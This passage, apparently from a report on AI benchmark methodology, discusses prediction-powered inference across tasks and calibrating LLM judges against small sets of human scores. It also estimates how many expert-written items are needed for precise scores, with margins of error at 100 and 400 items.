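*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) extends Boyeau's approach to many related tasks with only a few human labels each. A benchmark team could treat each topic as a task and pool information about the gap across topics, but it would still need matched pairs of questions.

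Calibrating questions takes more work than some results from automatic grading suggest. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that 30 to 100 human-scored essays are enough to remove most of the correctable error in a language model's essay grades. In *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, people scored 62 of the 420 items to check an AI judge. The human and AI scores ranked six models in nearly the same order, but the developers still estimated an uncertainty of 3 to 5 points in the absolute scores. In both cases, people and the AI marked the same answers. A grader that is consistently too strict needs much the same correction on every answer, whereas difficulty varies from question to question.

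The size of the expert-written set therefore still limits how precisely a benchmark can measure performance on experts' questions. A score near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way with 100 items, and about 4 points with 400. At the Hong Kong rate, 400 items would take about 380 hours. That many items would be enough to detect a 12-point gap between the two sets, but far too few to separate Opus from GPT-5.2 Pro.
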